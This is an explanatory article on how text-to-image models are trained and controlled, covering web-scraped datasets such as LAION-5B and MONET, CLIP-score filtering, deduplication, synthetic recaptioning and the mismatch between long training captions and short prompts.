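# Training text-to-image models on billions of captioned images and controlling what they produce

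## What a text-to-image system is and what controlling it involves

A text-to-image system produces a picture to match a written description, called a prompt, from a user or a program acting for the user. Someone who types "three red cups to the left of a blue teapot, no spoon" gets a new picture, which may look like a photograph, an oil painting or a page from a children's book. Well-known systems in late 2026 include OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Google's Nano Banana and Midjourney. Some accept more than a written prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes users supplying reference photographs, drawing a rough sketch in the chat window, or placing a comment on an image to direct an edit.

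The part that makes the picture is a neural network, in effect a very long formula whose results depend on numbers called parameters. DALL-E, OpenAI's first text-to-image model, had 12 billion parameters, which took up about 24 gigabytes of memory (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*). During training, a program gradually adjusts the parameters using a large collection of examples. They stay fixed when people use the model, so prompts don't change the model. If a user complains that a teapot came out red, the next user's teapots will not be affected unless the developer later trains the model again.

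Each training example is an image-text pair, a picture stored with text meant to describe it. DALL-E's developers collected 250 million pairs from the internet. The text for pictures from web pages is usually alt text, the description that a page attaches to an image. Accessibility guidelines recommend that alt text convey the same function or purpose as the picture, but Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that it often doesn't. They also distinguish descriptions of what is visible from captions, which explain the picture or add information. "Portrait of former First Lady Michelle Obama seated looking directly at us" is a description, while a line with her full name, birth year and birthplace is a caption. A model can't learn what sitting looks like from that caption.

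A network computes with numbers, so a text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, placed so that similar things lie close together. CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, learns from image-text pairs to place pictures and texts in one shared space so they can be compared. A CLIP score measures how well a text and an image match, using their embeddings from a CLIP-type model. DALL-E's developers used such a score to rank 512 candidate images for each caption and keep the best.

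They had 512 candidates to choose from because generation is partly random. A diffusion model, the most common kind of generator since about 2022, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt, settings and seed give the same image, and changing the seed gives a different one. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) held the seed constant while changing another setting to show what that setting did, in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper that introduced the method behind DALL-E 2.

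### What training fits

In the DALL-E 2 paper, the training data are pairs (x, y) of an image x and its caption y, and the finished system models P(x | y), the probability of the image given the text. For the prompt about the cups, a well-trained model gives relatively high probability to pictures like those that accompanied similar words in the training data, and almost none to a picture of a horse. The system generates an image by sampling from this distribution.

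Nobody could write the distribution out as a list. DALL-E compressed each picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 1,024 tokens, small codes that can each take 8,192 values, and the number of possible grids has about 4,000 digits. The model instead breaks the probability into a chain of small predictions:

P(t₁, …, t₁₀₂₄ | y) = P(t₁ | y) × P(t₂ | y, t₁) × … × P(t₁₀₂₄ | y, t₁, …, t₁₀₂₃)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the text and the tokens already in place. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the real image. A generator that works this way is an autoregressive image model. DALL-E 2 divides the problem differently. One network draws a CLIP image embedding z to suit the caption, and a second, a diffusion model, draws an image to suit the embedding:

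P(x | y) = P(z | y) × P(x | z, y)

Training adjusts the parameters so that the word "teapot" makes certain shapes and colours more likely, because the pictures captioned with that word contained them. Nobody defines a teapot as a vessel with a spout, a lid and a handle in either procedure.

In a drawing program, the user's commands determine the picture. A command to draw a red circle of a certain radius at a certain point produces that circle, and a loop that draws a cup three times produces three cups. No spoon appears unless a command calls for one, and a command that the program cannot carry out produces an error message. In a text-to-image system, the words in a prompt only shift the probabilities of different pictures, so a prompt for three cups can produce four without any warning. The developer cannot correct this by editing a line of code, but can change the training examples, the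 training procedure, or the checks and instructions around the model, and then test whether the pictures have improved.

The same looseness makes these systems useful. DALL-E could produce a plausible tapir made out of an accordion, with varying reliability, even though no one had programmed it to draw one.

### The model and the product around it

Most people use an image model as part of a larger product. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the chat model that receives a request automatically revises the prompt before image generation, and developers can read the revised prompt afterwards. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documents the same feature for OpenAI image models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode", in which the system can search the web and produce several images from a single prompt.

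Other parts of the product can block an image. OpenAI runs safety classifiers, separate models that check whether a request breaks its policy, before the request reaches the image model. Another model then monitors the input text and pictures and the finished image.

A test of a text-to-image product measures the whole system, and only access to the intermediate steps can show which part was responsible for a result. Suppose a user asks for cups and a teapot but no spoon, and the image contains no spoon. The image model may have handled "no spoon" correctly, or the chat model may have left out the word "spoon" when it rewrote the prompt.

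How much of this a user can see or change depends on how the developer distributes the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users send it requests. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Users who run an open-weight model on their own machine can set the seed, see exactly what text the model receives, train it further on their own pictures and leave out every filter. Users of a hosted model depend on the provider's choices, and the provider can withdraw the model. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from Azure on March 4, 2026, and existing deployments stopped working, so prompts refined for that model then had to work on a different one.

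### From DALL-E to image generation inside chat models

Researchers had generated small, blurry pictures from captions since 2015, but DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, was among the first systems to attract wide public attention. In best-of-five votes on captions from a standard test set, human judges found DALL-E's picture more realistic than one from an earlier system, DF-GAN, 90% of the time and a better match to the caption 93.3% of the time. DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022 with images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Midjourney opened to the public that July. In August 2022 Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, whose roughly one billion parameters anyone could download and run on a home computer with a modest graphics card. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in September 2023.

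Image generators were usually separate models until March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says this lets image generation draw on everything the chat model knows, and reports that the new system could transform existing images and reliably put written text into pictures. Google builds its image models on its chat model, Gemini, according to Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* described it as no longer a standalone product, since designers could use it in the same workspace where they wrote code and slides. Versions 2.5 and 2.6 followed in September and November. Midjourney, which remains a specialist, reached version 8.2 in August, according to AlternativeTo's *Midjourney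 v8.2 boosts image creativity, personalization and project organization* (2026).

Use has grown quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT Images and its programming interface. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on November 4, gives 4 billion a week, in a count that also lists Codex, the company's coding tool. Neither figure includes images made with Google's or Midjourney's services, or by people running open-weight models at home.

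### Specifying, predicting and restricting

Controlling a text-to-image system involves three tasks. Specifying means getting the system to produce what the user asked for. Predicting means knowing what will appear in the image, including details the prompt leaves open. Restricting means preventing the system from producing certain images, no matter who asks for them.

Even a simple prompt such as "three red cups to the left of a blue teapot, no spoon" poses several different difficulties for a model that has learned from captions. The model must draw the exact number of cups, give each color to the right object (attribute binding), get the spatial relation between the cups and the teapot right, and leave out the spoon. Mentioning a spoon may make the model more likely to draw one, because captions that mention spoons mostly accompany pictures that contain them.

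All four are known weak points of CLIP's text encoder. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) lists negation, spatial reasoning, numerical reasoning and fine distinctions between attributes among the failings found by earlier studies. A "bag of words" records which words occur but not their order or grammar, so it cannot distinguish red cups with a blue teapot from blue cups with a red teapot. The weakness matters beyond CLIP because early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's encoder to read prompts.

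DALL-E 2 showed the binding problem clearly. When asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it mixed up the colours more often than GLIDE, OpenAI's previous model, which did not work from CLIP embeddings. Its developers suspected that a CLIP embedding does not record which attribute belongs to which object. They had also fed the caption's text to the image-making network, hoping this would supply the missing information, but it helped little. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reviews early outside tests, which found that a property named in the prompt would usually appear somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object, and that the model failed on spatial relations. OpenAI describes its 2026 models as far better at following instructions, so the failure rates from 2022 are weak evidence about current systems, but count, binding, position and absence still need to be checked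 separately.

Sometimes a user gets an unwanted picture because the request was ambiguous. Hutchinson and colleagues ask whether a system given "a painting of a horse" should produce an image in the style of a painting or show a framed painting on a wall. "Three people holding a large book" could mean one book or three. A better model can't resolve this ambiguity, because either picture fits the request. The user has to say more, or the system has to ask for clarification or offer several versions.

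A prompt of reasonable length leaves most of the picture undecided, which makes the output harder to predict than it seems. The example prompt doesn't specify what the cups are made of, what they stand on, where the light comes from, the camera angle, or whether the result is a photograph or a cartoon. The model must fill in all of these. Hutchinson and colleagues note that some objects are implied without being named, as "a monkey cutting a cake" implies something to cut with. A tea table may well imply a spoon in the same way, which would explain why a user needs to forbid it. Other details, such as what counts as breakfast or a pet, vary by country and culture. When a prompt mentions people, the details the model fills in can repeat social stereotypes. One picture reveals little about these tendencies, but a user can generate many from the same prompt with different seeds to see which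 details vary and which recur.

Restrictions can involve parties other than the user. A provider may want to block sexual images of real people, or near-copies of training photographs, even when the user wants them. A user who writes "no spoon" is also restricting the image, but wants the restriction to hold and will try again if it fails, while someone seeking a forbidden image will reword the prompt until it gets through. A provider can remove material from the training data, alter the trained model, or check requests and finished images. These checks work only while the provider runs the system, so they do not restrict someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Even on a hosted service, rare failures add up. At 4 billion images a week, a failure rate of one in a million produces 4,000 unwanted images a week.

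## Collecting and filtering billions of image-text pairs

Developers first influence a text-to-image model when they choose its training data. The model usually draws subjects that are common in that data better than rare ones. Nobody can pick millions of pictures by hand, so developers write programs that gather whatever is available and discard anything that fails a series of automatic tests. Those tests determine most of the data the model is trained on.

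### How LAION-5B came together

In 2022 the companies behind the leading models kept their training sets private. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released a public collection called LAION-5B so that outsiders could train and study such models too. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes each step of how the collection was built.

Collection started with Common Crawl, a public web archive that publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Recent snapshots each covered around 3 billion pages. A program searched the HTML of the archived pages for image tags with alt text and extracted the image link and text from each. A language detector then sorted the texts into English, other languages and those whose language it could not identify.

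LAION then downloaded the images from the original websites, using about 300 small cloud computers in parallel. Each computer processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links take four to six months. The programs dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with oversized, redundant and possibly malicious files.

CLIP did most of the filtering. For each pair, the software computed an image embedding u and a text embedding v, and then their cosine similarity:

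s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

This CLIP score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. It used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26 for all other texts. A photograph of a teapot with the alt text "blue enamel teapot" would probably pass, while the same photograph with the text "click to enlarge" would probably fail. This filtering removed around 90% of roughly 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion.

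Of these, 2.32 billion have English text and 2.26 billion have text in more than 100 other languages, with Russian and French the most common. The remaining 1.27 billion have no clear language, often because the text is just the name of a product or place.

Each entry also has two scores between 0 and 1, for how likely the picture is to have a watermark and how likely it is to be pornographic or sexualised. LAION tried to remove illegal material but left other offensive pictures in the set so that each user could choose a cut-off. The detector used for the second score flagged 3% of the images, or about 175 million, as unsafe. Researchers later found child abuse material in the dataset, as discussed in a later section.

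### Links and files

LAION-5B is a table of image links, texts and scores, so anyone who wants to train on it must download the images from the original websites. Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that ten machines could do this in a week.

If a website's owner deletes a picture, anyone who downloads LAION-5B later won't get it. This gives people some way to withdraw their images, but two teams who download the dataset a year apart will train on different data. LAION does not guarantee that the links will keep working or offer an archive of the dataset's original state. Whoever controls a web address can also tamper with an openly scraped dataset by changing the picture that later users download from that address.

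Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, instead published the image files themselves, 12.9 terabytes in all, so they used only pictures whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. They started with 110.6 million images, a tiny fraction of what LAION had. Of these, 87.7% came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and the rest from Wikimedia. The dataset is stable, but its subjects are largely whatever Flickr users chose to photograph and share under permissive terms.

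### From 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million

Developers now often build smaller datasets from LAION-5B. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) started with 2.9 billion pairs from nine open sources and kept 103.8 million, about 3.6%. Nearly all of the original pairs came from the English part of LAION-5B (2.1 billion) and from COYO (747 million), another collection of web images with alt text.

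| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| LAION and COYO images below 512 × 512 pixels or with an aesthetic score below 5.0 | about 2.8 billion | about 91 million from these two sources |
| Repeats within each source, after adding the smaller sources | 19.7 million | 121.1 million |
| Unsafe images | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
| Repeats and near-copies across the merged set | 7.2 million | 111.5 million |
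| Small images from the other sources | 1.9 million | |
| Images from stock-photo websites | 2.4 million | |
| Images with likely watermarks | 3.4 million | 103.8 million |

The aesthetic score is a model's estimate of how attractive people would find a picture. The thresholds for this score and for image size removed about 97% of the LAION and COYO images before the more elaborate checks began. All the later stages combined removed only 14.3% of the merged set, so changing those first two thresholds would have the largest effect on which pictures MONET contains.

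The filters also changed the balance between sources. About 2% of the LAION images survived, compared with 75% from CommonCatalog and 83% from Megalith, two collections of Flickr photographs. The combined share of these two collections rose from less than 1% of the raw pool to 18% of the final set. The builders also added synthetic images generated by other text-to-image models, which rose from about 0.5% of the raw pool to 13% of MONET, or 13.8 million images.

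Aubin and colleagues trained two models with the same design, one on MONET and one on 103.8 million images drawn at random from the raw pool. The MONET model did better on GenEval, which tests whether objects, counts, colours and positions match the prompt, and on CLIP score and aesthetic score. The aesthetic result is unsurprising because the builders had already removed most images with low aesthetic scores. The GenEval result is better evidence that the processing helped, though the comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

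### Finding duplicates

Popular pictures appear on the web thousands of times, in different sizes, with different crops and under different captions. Each extra copy gives the picture more weight in training, and the model is more likely to reproduce repeated images, as a later section explains. Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical files have identical checksums. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity and a threshold for treating two images as duplicates.

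MONET removed repeated links and then looked for copies of the same picture with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image. The hash converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and separates its coarse patterns from its fine detail. It keeps the 64 coarsest values and records each as 1 if it lies above the median and 0 otherwise. If two fingerprints differ in very few places, the pictures are probably the same image at different sizes or levels of compression. The method misses copies that have been flipped or cropped. It also produces false matches. Pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug had nearly identical fingerprints because each showed a small object on a plain background.

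The builders next used SSCD, a neural network trained to give an image and its altered copies similar embeddings. For each image they looked up the 64 nearest neighbours and linked every pair with a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more. They kept one image from each linked group, favouring high resolution. Because links can form chains, two fairly different images can end up in the same group if both resemble a third. SSCD embeddings also depend little on the text in an image. Two bar charts made from the same template, with unrelated data, scored about 0.9, so this step can delete charts and quotation cards that differ only in their words.

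Chandrasegaran and colleagues used the same kind of embedding but required much higher similarity before removing an image. Among pairs that scored above 0.90, they still found distinct photographs with a different pose or viewpoint. They removed the lower-resolution image of a pair only if the pair scored above 0.9625, and thinned out groups linked at 0.90 only if the group had at least five members. Aubin and colleagues had also inspected pairs by eye, and judged those above 0.75 to be consistently near-duplicates. The two teams worked with different images and probably had different aims. Photographers often upload several frames of one scene to Flickr, and a team with a limited supply of licensed images has good reason to keep them.

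Testing a deduplication threshold on a small sample can underestimate how many images it will remove, because a random 3% sample contains both copies of a duplicated picture only about 0.1% of the time. Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore counted removals D in six samples of increasing size N, fitted the curve D(N) = A × N^β, and extended it to the full set. For a threshold of 0.95, they predicted 9.6 million removals. Their final rule was more cautious and left 101.3 million images.

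### How large training sets are now

"Billions of images" can refer to what a developer collected or to what the model trained on. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes collecting over 10 billion raw images, keeping less than 45% of them after filtering, and adding specialised collections to reach nearly 5 billion for training. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a related video model, describes selecting 5 billion images from a pool of over 10 billion, with 1 billion reserved for later stages of training. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the company MOSI and Chinese universities, describes cutting about 5 billion images to 3 billion by removing duplicates and AI-generated images.

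Other recent models use far less training data. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) reports using about 800 million images, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports about 374 million, 48 million of them synthetic.

| Source | Raw pool | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann and colleagues, LAION-5B | about 50 billion | 5.85 billion |
| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | over 10 billion | nearly 5 billion |
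| *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | about 5 billion | about 3 billion |
| *Lens* | not stated | about 800 million |
| *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* | not stated | about 374 million |
| Aubin and colleagues, MONET | 2.9 billion | 103.8 million |
| Chandrasegaran and colleagues, GPIC | 110.6 million | 101.3 million |

The training sets of HunyuanImage 3.0 and MOSS-Image contain billions of images, while MONET has billions only in its raw pool. A figure in the billions can also count repeated uses of the same image. In the first stage of its training, Lens processed about 1.2 billion images from a set of 800 million, which means many were used more than once.

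Adding up the sizes of public datasets overstates the number of different images, because several large datasets come from Common Crawl and overlap heavily. NVIDIA's 326 million web pairs include GPIC, CommonCatalog and Megalith, which all draw on Flickr. NVIDIA describes filtering these pairs for watermarks, poor quality and mismatched captions but doesn't mention searching for duplicates, so the total may include repeats.

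A model can produce good results without billions of training pairs. Lens, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, performed as well as larger open models on several standard tests. Its developers attribute much of this to detailed captions, which the next section covers.

### What the filters do to the mix

Filtering for quality also changes which subjects, styles and languages remain. The clearest measured example is text inside images. Tencent's team used detectors to remove collages and images with watermarks, logos, prominent borders or large amounts of text, a filter that also removes posters, packaging, book pages and screenshots. The team then added separate collections of text-related images, graphic design and stylised pictures. Microsoft similarly added private posters and slides, and text that a program had drawn onto random backgrounds.

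MOSI's researchers measured the effect of filtering without such a repair. They started with 1.18 billion deduplicated and recaptioned images from ReLAION, a revised version of LAION's data. They trained one small model on all of them and another on the 43% that passed an additional filter. The filter set limits on size, shape, brightness, colour saturation and watermark area, and required a minimum amount of visual variety. The model trained on the filtered images scored 0.1180 for rendering text, compared with 0.5243 for the other model. Its GenEval score was also slightly lower, at 0.624 compared with 0.648, and the two models scored almost the same on DPG-Bench, a test with long and detailed prompts.

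The experiment didn't test each limit separately, but posters and slides often have plain backgrounds, strong colours and lettering across the picture, so several of the limits could have removed them. Each side of the comparison had only one training run, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a fall of more than three quarters is unlikely to be due to chance. MOSI kept flawed pictures and had the captions mention the watermark or the blur. A model trained this way can learn to connect a watermark with the word "watermark" and may be less likely to add one when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

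In MONET, Aubin and colleagues found that filtering helped, while MOSI found that it hurt, but the two started from different data. MONET's comparison was with a raw pool full of duplicates and unsuitable images. MOSI's baseline had already been filtered by LAION's CLIP threshold, deduplicated and recaptioned. Both results seem compatible with removing duplicates and unsuitable images but filtering no further. MONET's comparison also didn't measure text rendering, where MOSI found the greatest damage.

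Aesthetic filters favour polished pictures. Tencent's artists wrote a standard based on colour, light and shadow, and composition, and the team trained a scoring model on it. A good diagram or an ordinary kitchen snapshot may score poorly by that standard. But casual photography was still the largest style category in MONET after its builders applied an aesthetic cut-off. Nudity filters also affect style. One of MONET's three nudity detectors rejected some sculptures and paintings, and the builders removed every image that at least one detector flagged.

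Filtering captions by language also changes which pictures end up in a dataset. MONET's builders left out the non-English part of LAION-5B because they considered translating captions later more reliable than using noisy alt text in many languages. Translation can supply Russian or Korean captions, but it cannot restore the excluded pictures from Russian and Korean websites. When the builders used a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) to examine about 5 million MONET images, they found that European and North American settings dominated, and that both light and dark skin tones were under-represented compared with medium ones. They attribute these imbalances mostly to the original sources. Lens was trained only on English captions, but it accepts prompts in Chinese, French and other languages because its text encoder already handles those languages. How well it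 draws a local dish or festival still depends on the pictures in its training data.

Developers disagree about whether to train on AI-generated images. Tencent and MOSI try to remove them from scraped data, and Tencent warns in its report that they distort the natural distribution and make training harder. Microsoft, NVIDIA and MONET's builders add synthetic images on purpose. Aubin and colleagues trained small models with different proportions of synthetic images and measured the distance between the models' outputs and real photographs (lower is better). It was 8.1 with no synthetic images, 7.2 with 75% and 15.0 with only synthetic images, and the all-synthetic model also produced less varied pictures. Developers who add synthetic images know which model made them and can control their share, which isn't possible with unlabelled ones scraped from the web.

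### How CLIP's blind spots pass into the data

CLIP is weak on word order, number and position, so a pair can pass the 0.28 threshold even if its alt text swaps the colours of a cup and a teapot, gives the wrong number of cups or puts them on the wrong side. LAION's filter therefore removes captions about the wrong subject much more reliably than captions with the wrong details. A model trained on the remaining pairs gets unreliable examples of number, position and attribute binding (which attribute belongs to which object). CLIP also cuts off text after 77 tokens, or pieces of words, so errors beyond that point don't affect the score.

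The filter also makes the opposite mistake of discarding correct pairs. If CLIP's training data had few examples of a subject, it may give a correct caption a low score. This probably affects rare animals and regional foods under their local names. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that by filtering with CLIP, "we also incur its flaws and model biases". They used a small version of CLIP because OpenAI had not released the larger ones when the work began, and they expected a larger one to make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

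New captions can correct details in the pairs that the CLIP filter kept, but they can't bring back the images it rejected. About 45% of MONET's images come from LAION, so they had already passed its CLIP threshold. LAION's detector for sexual images, its aesthetic score and the duplicate search in Lens also depend on CLIP embeddings, so several checks may fail together if CLIP can't distinguish two things.

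### Why nobody can inspect the whole

A person looking at one pair per second without stopping would need about 185 years to get through LAION-5B, or more than 550 years working eight hours a day. Even MONET would take over three years without a break.

People can look at a random sample instead, which works well for common things but reveals little about rare ones. If an inspector checks 10,000 random pairs and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad pairs could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 1.75 million pairs in LAION-5B. LAION also published a search tool that can find rare pictures, but only if someone thinks to search for them.

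Other models can be used to classify the images instead, but the results depend on what those models can recognise. Aubin and colleagues classified MONET's contents in two ways. An object detector classified 35.3% as people and 2.1% as design, art and graphics, while a CLIP-based classifier gave 22.5% and 9.3%. The detector could recognise only 80 kinds of object, and "book" was the only one that counted as design. Aubin and colleagues trusted the CLIP-based figures more because that classifier had about 2,700 categories, but CLIP's own errors affect those figures.

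### What closed developers disclose

Outsiders can at least sample an open dataset. OpenAI publishes much less about its image models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists three categories of training data: publicly available information from the internet, information from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It gives no total, no proportions and no names of datasets or partners. It says OpenAI filters this data to maintain quality and reduce personal information, and uses safety classifiers against harmful and sexual content, but it gives no thresholds or removal rates. In 2021, OpenAI did publish the number of image-text pairs it used to train DALL-E.

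Developers can release a model's parameters without fully describing its training data. Alibaba's *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), which accompanies an open-weight model, lists web-scale, licensed and synthetic sources for its image-text pairs but doesn't give the number of pairs. Tencent gives counts and describes its filters but doesn't list its sources.

Midjourney has published very little. In a 2022 Forbes interview, its founder, David Holz, described the training data as a big scrape of the internet and said the company used open datasets, which he did not name. Users who want to know whether the model was trained on many pictures of a particular bird or building have to generate an image of it and judge from the result.

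## Captioning the images for training

A text-to-image model learns to connect words with what pictures show from the captions paired with its training images. If captions rarely mention where objects stand, the model gets few examples of what "to the left of" looks like. Most developers therefore replace or supplement the scraped captions with descriptions written by a vision-language model, a step called recaptioning.

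### What alt text leaves out

Suppose a shop's website has a photograph of three red cups standing to the left of a blue teapot. Its alt text might be:

> Enamel tea set, gift boxed, free UK delivery

A full description of the same photograph might be:

> Three red enamel cups stand in a row on a pale wooden table, to the left of a blue enamel teapot with a curved spout. The cups are empty, and there is no spoon on the table. The wall behind is plain white, and soft daylight comes from a window on the right.

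A CLIP filter would probably accept the alt text, because "tea set" fits the picture. But a model can't learn from it what "three", "red", "blue" or "left" look like.

Real alt text may not describe the picture at all. Betker, Goh and colleagues give three scraped examples in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3. A picture of a bathtub had the text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", a jar of rhubarb liqueur had "23 (19 of 30) 1200", and a quilt with an iron on it had "is he finished...just about!". Even relevant alt text often omits background objects, any writing in the picture, and the position, number, colour and size of objects.

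Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated how often captions include some of these details. They searched several datasets for phrases such as "right of", then read samples of 100 matches to see how many described something visible ("right of way" doesn't). In the English part of LAION-5B, they estimate that 0.1% of captions give a spatial relation, 1.7% give a count and 0.1% say that something is absent. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%. With over two billion captions, 0.1% is still about two million examples, but they have to cover every spatial relation between every kind of object.

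Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to ordinary habits of communication. Someone with a photograph of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", because readers rarely care which is on the left, and won't mention which animals are absent. Collecting more web pages won't help much, since people write captions the same way across the web. Paid annotators also leave out these details. In COCO, a dataset captioned by crowdworkers, the estimates are 3.7% for spatial relations, 10.4% for counts and 0.1% for absence.

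### The DALL-E 3 experiments

OpenAI's answer was to build a captioning model, which works like a language model that also receives an embedding of the picture. Training maximises

L(t, i) = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | tⱼ₋ₖ, …, tⱼ₋₁, F(i))

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the caption and F(i) is the CLIP embedding of image i. In other words, training raises the probability of each token in the real caption, given the k tokens before it and the picture. After training on scraped pairs, the model was as reluctant to describe details as the people who had written the alt text. The team then trained one version further on captions that covered only the main subject, and another on long captions that also covered the background, style, colours and visible text. For the bathtub, the first version wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The second wrote about 75 words, including three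 pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant.

Betker and colleagues next trained three image models of the same design on the same pictures. The first used only the original captions, the second used 95% short synthetic captions, and the third used 95% long synthetic captions. Each processed about a billion images, counting repeats. The team then generated 50,000 images with each model and compared CLIP scores. Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first when measured against the original captions, and much higher when measured against long synthetic captions.

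A second experiment compared models trained with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long synthetic captions. Each time an image came up in training, a program chose at random between its synthetic and original captions, using the model's percentage as the probability of choosing the synthetic one. The 65% model fell so far behind that the team stopped training it. Among the others, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave a higher CLIP score, though the differences were less than one point on a scale of 100. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 with 95% synthetic and 5% original captions.

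The remaining 5% was a precaution. Image models pick up accidental patterns in their training text, so if every caption starts with "a" and ends with a full stop, prompts in another style may work less well. The team never tried 100%, so the experiment doesn't show that the precaution was necessary. It also provides little evidence about number and position, two things CLIP handles poorly. DALL-E 3 later beat DALL-E 2 by wide margins in tests of prompt following, but Betker and colleagues warn that it had many other improvements, so the gain can't all be attributed to the captions.

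### How developers write captions now

By 2026 recaptioning was routine, and developers differed mainly in how much of the web text they kept. In *Nucleus-Image* (2026), the company Nucleus AI describes sorting images by how well the scraped text matches the picture, using a CLIP-based score:

| Match score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 0.65 | Keep the web text as a candidate caption |
| 0.30 to 0.65 | Write an improved caption from the picture and the web text |
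| Below 0.30 | Write a new caption from the picture, with only background information about its source |

The team set these thresholds by checking them against a sample that people had labelled. The scale is probably different from LAION's, where English pairs passed at 0.28. The middle group exists because web text often contains names that nobody could work out from the image, such as the maker of a teapot. Because the sorting depends on CLIP, it misses the same things as LAION's filter. A fast captioning model handles ordinary pictures, while more accurate ones handle diagrams and pictures containing text, where a model is more likely to invent details. Captions range from one sentence to a comprehensive description. About 700 million images yield roughly 1.5 billion image-text pairs.

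Li, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image*, kept some of the original web captions, mainly so that users could still put "high quality" or "4k" in a prompt. Vision-language models don't naturally use such keywords when they describe a picture, so a generator trained only on their captions would have little chance to learn them. The researchers recaptioned all their images from LAION and COYO, but when the original caption had a high CLIP score, they chose at random between the old and new captions during training.

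Caption style also affects the generator. Aubin and colleagues captioned the MONET dataset with four models, whose styles ranged from brief to very detailed, so that no single style would dominate. In a smaller experiment, they trained four generators, each on a different captioner's text, and a fifth on a mixture. The fifth generator's images matched their prompts best. The generator trained only on the wordiest captions produced more realistic images but did worse on prompts in other styles. The test prompts came equally from all four captioners, which favoured the mixture, but real users also write in many styles. Recaptioning took about 79% of the 175,000 GPU-hours spent on the dataset.

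Other developers use a single strong captioner and long descriptions. Microsoft's *Lens* reports using GPT-4.1 to write captions averaging 109 words for the 800 million images. To test the effect of caption length, Microsoft trained three small generators on the same 130 million images, one with brief captions, one with detailed captions, and one with an equal mixture. The generator trained on detailed captions had the best GenEval results.

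### Long captions and short prompts

A generator trained on paragraphs may do badly with the short prompts that people often type. The clearest measurements come from Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, a Princeton study of design choices in text-to-image models. They wrote a long and a short caption for each picture in ImageNet-22K, a large photograph collection, and trained six models with different proportions of the two. They then ran GenEval, whose prompts are short, in several versions:

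| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts expanded into a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on the original prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times, which adds length but no information, raised its score to 0.49, so prompt length alone caused much of the problem. Expanding the prompts with a language model raised the score to 0.73, well above the best score of the model trained on short captions. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained their final model only on long captions and expanded prompts before generation.

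Betker and colleagues had seen the same pattern with DALL-E 3. When GPT-4 expanded the prompts in the DrawBench test, the share of images that an automatic judge accepted rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gains for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL were only 3 to 4 percentage points.

The Lens result seems to conflict with the bottom row of the table, since detailed captions did better there on the same benchmark. The two results would agree if Microsoft's team had expanded its test prompts. Lens also used a much larger and more varied image set and a different text encoder, which may have made its small models less sensitive to length.

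Because of this mismatch, a model may fail on the prompt "three red cups and a blue teapot" even if it could draw the same scene from a paragraph-long description. Hosted products usually rewrite the prompt, so their users don't notice the problem. Someone running an open-weight model without this step has to write the longer description themselves.

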